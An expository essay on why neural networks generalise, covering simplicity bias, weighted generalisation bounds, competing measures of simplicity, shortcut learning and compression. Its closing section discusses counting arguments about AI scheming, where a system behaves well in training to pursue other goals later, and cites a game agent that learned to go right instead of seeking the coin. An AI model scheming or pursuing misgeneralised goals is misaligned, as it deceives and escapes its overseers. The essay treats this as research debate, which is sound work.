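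Larger networks do not necessarily generalise worse, and with well-chosen regularisation they usually generalise better. The extra parameters must capture real structure in the data, and training must favour simple fits from those available to the larger network. The risk of poor generalisation is greatest when a network is only just large enough to fit noisy labels, or when one with spare capacity trains repeatedly on the same examples with nothing to prevent it from memorising them.

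## Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Many researchers explain why large networks generalise by saying that training favours simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers, think that these explanations leave out a step. Researchers find that training favours some of the functions that fit the data, call those functions simple, and then assume that simple functions predict well. Older theory had a theorem to support that assumption, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the newer explanations rely on the word "simplicity" instead.

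### Simple classes and simple functions

In classical learning theory, the class of functions has to be simple, but the functions in it can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a learner must choose from 1,024 tables of answers to the seven-bit problem, each filled in by tossing coins. Almost none of these tables can be compressed. Yet if one of them fits 64 training examples, the bound on its error is 15.5%, the same as for any other class of 1,024 functions chosen in advance.

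The classical argument therefore doesn't assume that simple rules are more often true. If the class is a bad match for the task, the mismatch will be detectable because none of its functions will fit the labels. The chance that any of the 1,024 random tables agrees with 64 labels from an unrelated rule is less than one in 10^16.

Classical theory also offers a method for large classes, structural risk minimisation. The learner arranges smaller classes in order of capacity and picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. It accepts some training errors in exchange for a simpler class. A network that fits every label accepts none, so Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that neither classical explanation applies to it.

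They also object that a function is simple only relative to the language used to describe it. One can describe a yes-or-no function of seven bits by listing its 128 outputs, or by listing where it differs from some fixed random list R. In the first language, "always yes" has a short description and R takes about 128 bits. In the second, R has a short description and "always yes" takes about 128 bits. Nothing in the learning problem determines which language is right.

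### The case for soft preferences

Wilson thinks the missing theorem has existed for decades. The central idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions that doesn't rule out the others. For example, a polynomial of degree 15 can follow very irregular data. If training penalises coefficients more heavily for higher powers of x, the fitted polynomial will use the high powers only when the low ones can't fit the data.

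Wilson compared this penalised polynomial with an unpenalised one of degree 15 and one of degree 2, on data from three different curves and with 10 to 100 training points. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others in every case. Penalising all the coefficients equally is a worse choice, and Wilson says this is why polynomials of intermediate degree seemed best in a well-known textbook example.

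The theorem is the bound that gives each function h its own probability P(h). Its proof takes three steps:

1. For any single function, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples.
2. Give each function its own margin t, wider for less probable functions, so that this chance equals δ × P(h).
3. Add up the chances over all functions. The probabilities sum to at most 1, so the total is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function stays within its margin, including the one that training returns.

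At no point does the proof require P to describe the world, or even the preferences of the learner.

P must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. Suppose a learner memorises 64 random yes/no labels, and someone then chooses a P that assigns probability 1 to the function it returned. With δ = 0.05, the formula would limit the error to 15%, although the expected error on new strings is 50%.

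The bound depends heavily on the choice of the prior P, as the two languages for seven-bit functions show. Under a prior that favours compressible lists of outputs, "always yes" has a useful guarantee after 64 "yes" labels. Under a prior based on differences from R, the same function is so improbable that the bound, though still valid, allows more errors than guessing would produce.

### How much of the gap the bounds close

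The weighted bound connects the simplicity of individual functions with generalisation if "simple" means "short in a code chosen beforehand", so the claim that no theorem does this is too strong when taken literally. The bound also covers the classical case, since giving each of |H| functions the probability 1/|H| turns ln(1/P) into ln |H|. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves remark that Wilson's theorem is essentially the one behind structural risk minimisation.

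They answer that these bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. But the classical theorem also depends on the data, because a small class gives a low error only if it contains a function that fits the data well.

One can calculate the largest possible gap for a small class before collecting any data, but a weighted bound depends on which function training returns, so its guarantee is known only after training. If that function has a short code, the guarantee holds without any further assumption about the world. This does not explain why training on photographs or text produces short codes.

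Wilson argues that neural networks and naturally occurring data are both biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity. He justifies ignoring the choice of programming language with the invariance theorem, under which switching languages changes a description's length by no more than the length of a translating program, typically a few kilobytes at most. Whether that is negligible depends on the amount of data. One kilobyte is 8,000 bits, and a description of that length allows a gap of 5 points with a million examples but 24 points with 50,000. The theorem's bound can also be too large to help when a language is built around a particular function. A program that translates from the language based on R has to contain R, which for a large network could be as long as the network's own file.

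Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that when labels are noisy, any bound on the gap between training error and true error is vacuous for a network that fits every training label. If 10% of labels are unpredictable, no function can have a true error below 10%, so the network's gap is at least 10 points however many examples it sees. This stops the bound from shrinking to zero as data accumulate, but a bound of 12 points would still be very informative, because it would show that the network is nearly as good as possible.

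They consider three places where the assumption about data might come from:

- The world itself may be simple. They find this too strong a metaphysical claim to rest an explanation on.
- People may make data simple when they choose categories and collect standardised examples. This is more plausible for labelled images than for text from the web, which developers mostly take as they find it.
- Particular kinds of data may have particular structure. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, point to statistical regularities in natural images that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

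The last is the easiest to test, but it gives up the idea of one principle for all tasks. The useful preference in some domains may also not be for simplicity.

### Measures of simplicity that disagree

Preferring simple functions still requires choosing a measure of simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose one that they call effective degree. They record the network's output along a straight line from one input to another and fit it with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family in which the polynomial of degree k swings between −1 and 1 exactly k times. They multiply each degree by the size of its coefficient, add up the results and average over many pairs of inputs. A normalised version divides by the sum of the coefficients' sizes.

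As the input moves from 0 to 1, one possible output rises in a steep straight line from 0 to 10. Another is a small wave, one tenth of the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10, which swings ten times between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Measure | Steep line | Faint wave |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (all upward and downward movement) | 10 | 2 |
| Effective degree | 5 | 1 |
| Effective degree, normalised | 0.5 | 10 |
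| Ordinary polynomial degree | 1 | 10 |

The line is more complex than the wave by the first two measures but less complex by the last two, so even the two versions of effective degree give opposite rankings.

Other measures of simplicity also conflict. In the matrix-completion example with one free entry, the norm is smallest when that entry is 0, but the matrix approaches rank one as the entry grows. Parity has a very short description but the highest possible frequency for a function of bits, because changing any single bit changes its output. A smooth curve through a thousand arbitrary points has a low frequency but a long description.

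The disagreement also appears in trained networks. Across 27 training configurations of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between effective degree and the generalisation gap. The Euclidean norm of the weights was negatively correlated with the gap, so networks that were simpler by that measure tended to have larger gaps. When a network grokked division modulo 97, its effective degree rose while it memorised, peaked near the point where it began to generalise, and then fell. The norm of its weights rose throughout. Grokking was therefore a move to a simpler function if simplicity is measured by effective degree, but not if it is measured by the norm of the weights.

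The 0.94 somewhat overstates the correlation, because they reported whichever version of effective degree correlated best. Their training experiments are stronger evidence. Adding a penalty on effective degree raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. Part of the gain came from using the true labels at the two ends of each line, but accuracy still reached 90.0% without them.

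Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found that a measure of simplicity can also miss a change. They worked with CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and replaced the ReLU units in the image network with progressively smoother ones. A measure based on total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, but the network's sensitivity to coarse image patterns rose from 1.59 to 2.42 times its sensitivity to fine ones. Total variation can't distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, a steep straight line is simple but has high total variation.

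How strong the preference should be also depended on the task. Models with a stronger bias towards coarse patterns did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while more complex models better resisted adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors.

### Tasks that need a different preference

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is harmful. They used a search to design an activation function for each dataset instead of choosing one themselves. The function consisted of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to reduce the network's error on held-out data.

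For image classification, the search found almost no improvement. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very similar to the widely used GELU. The result changed when networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, under squared loss. ReLU networks became less accurate, and the new activation functions clearly helped by producing more complex functions. Since both tasks used the same images, the simplicity of natural images can't be the whole reason why ReLU suits image classification.

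On 16 tabular datasets, such as records of electricity prices, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions matched them. The complexity that gave the best accuracy varied by dataset. On 22 algorithmic tasks, including modular arithmetic, networks with a single activation function learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks. On modular addition, learned activation functions made networks generalise about ten times sooner and nearly eliminated grokking.

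These comparisons favour the learned activation functions, because the search tunes them to the task while ReLU stays fixed. The networks were also small and fully connected, and other parts of a modern architecture may already weaken the bias toward simple functions. Still, the experiments show that this bias, with simplicity measured by total variation, depends on the network's design and suits only some tasks.

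### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A preference for simplicity can do harm even when the network predicts well on data like its training data. Shah and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks may rely entirely on the simplest of several predictive features. Relying on a feature that predicts the label in training, but not where people want to use the network, is called shortcut learning.

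Teney and colleagues repeated this kind of test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, where either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks used only the digit, and when only the picture was informative, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. An activation function designed to favour the picture made the networks rely on it more, but with enough further training they relied mainly on the digit again. Finding this function also required validation images in which only the picture was informative, so someone had to know in advance which feature the network should use.

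Neither the classical bounds nor the weighted ones rule out such failures, because both apply only when new examples come from the same source as the training data. A network that uses only the digit generalises well to new examples from that source.

Which feature a network learns also depends on how much data it has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a network learns the rule that gives the shortest two-part code for the data. The first part describes the rule and has a fixed length, while the second corrects the rule's mistakes and grows with every example.

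Suppose a network can classify digits by their colour, their shape or a small watermark. The colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty per label. The shape rule takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The watermark rule takes 20,000, because the network has to learn many separate patterns, and leaves 0.1. The totals in bits are:

| Training examples | Colour | Shape | Watermark |
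|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,200 | 20,100 |
| 50,000 | 30,100 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| 500,000 | 300,100 | 102,000 | 70,000 |

If only the shape is reliable outside the training data, more data helps at first because it discourages reliance on the colour shortcut. Beyond 180,000 examples, adding data does harm by encouraging the model to learn the watermark.

Marty and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with added colours and watermarks. As the dataset grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermark patterns. The real networks switched gradually and used both features in between.

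The prediction is less independent than the correlation suggests. To estimate the length of a rule, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss from before the networks had learned it. "Simple" here means "learnable from few examples by this kind of network". This measure is good for forecasting what the network will do, but it can't explain why some features are easier for the network to learn than others.

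### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

The same issues arise in a dispute about AI safety. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as one that starts from the premise that a space contains far more Xs than Ys and concludes that, without a strong reason to expect a Y, one will probably get an X. The safety researcher Joe Carlsmith used such an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training only to serve some other goal later. He argued that many different goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object, in the AI Optimists blog's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from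 992 of 100 million possible problems, although nearly all the functions that fit those 992 get the rest wrong. They also call "simplicity" ambiguous, and argue that if it means a short description in an efficient code, it is just another word for likelihood. In a reply to the post, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are equivalent when done properly, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free and so can be satisfied in more ways. Counting weighted this way correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it could still favour unwanted goals, since some of them may have very short specifications.

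The evidence shows that training doesn't select evenly among the functions that fit the data, so the number of possible goals is little evidence of which is likely. It doesn't show which goals training favours. Systems with different goals can give the same answers on every training example, and researchers haven't tested any measure of simplicity for goals against trained systems. Belrose and Pope argue that the bias towards low-frequency functions counts against scheming, which requires a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues. That is a reasonable guess, but enough training can overcome the bias, as it does in networks that memorise random labels. The shortcut experiments partly support both sides, because training can favour a rule that nobody wanted, and different data can change which rule it favours. One commenter on the post gives an example from Langosco and colleagues,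 who trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin around in about 2% of the training episodes was enough to correct this.
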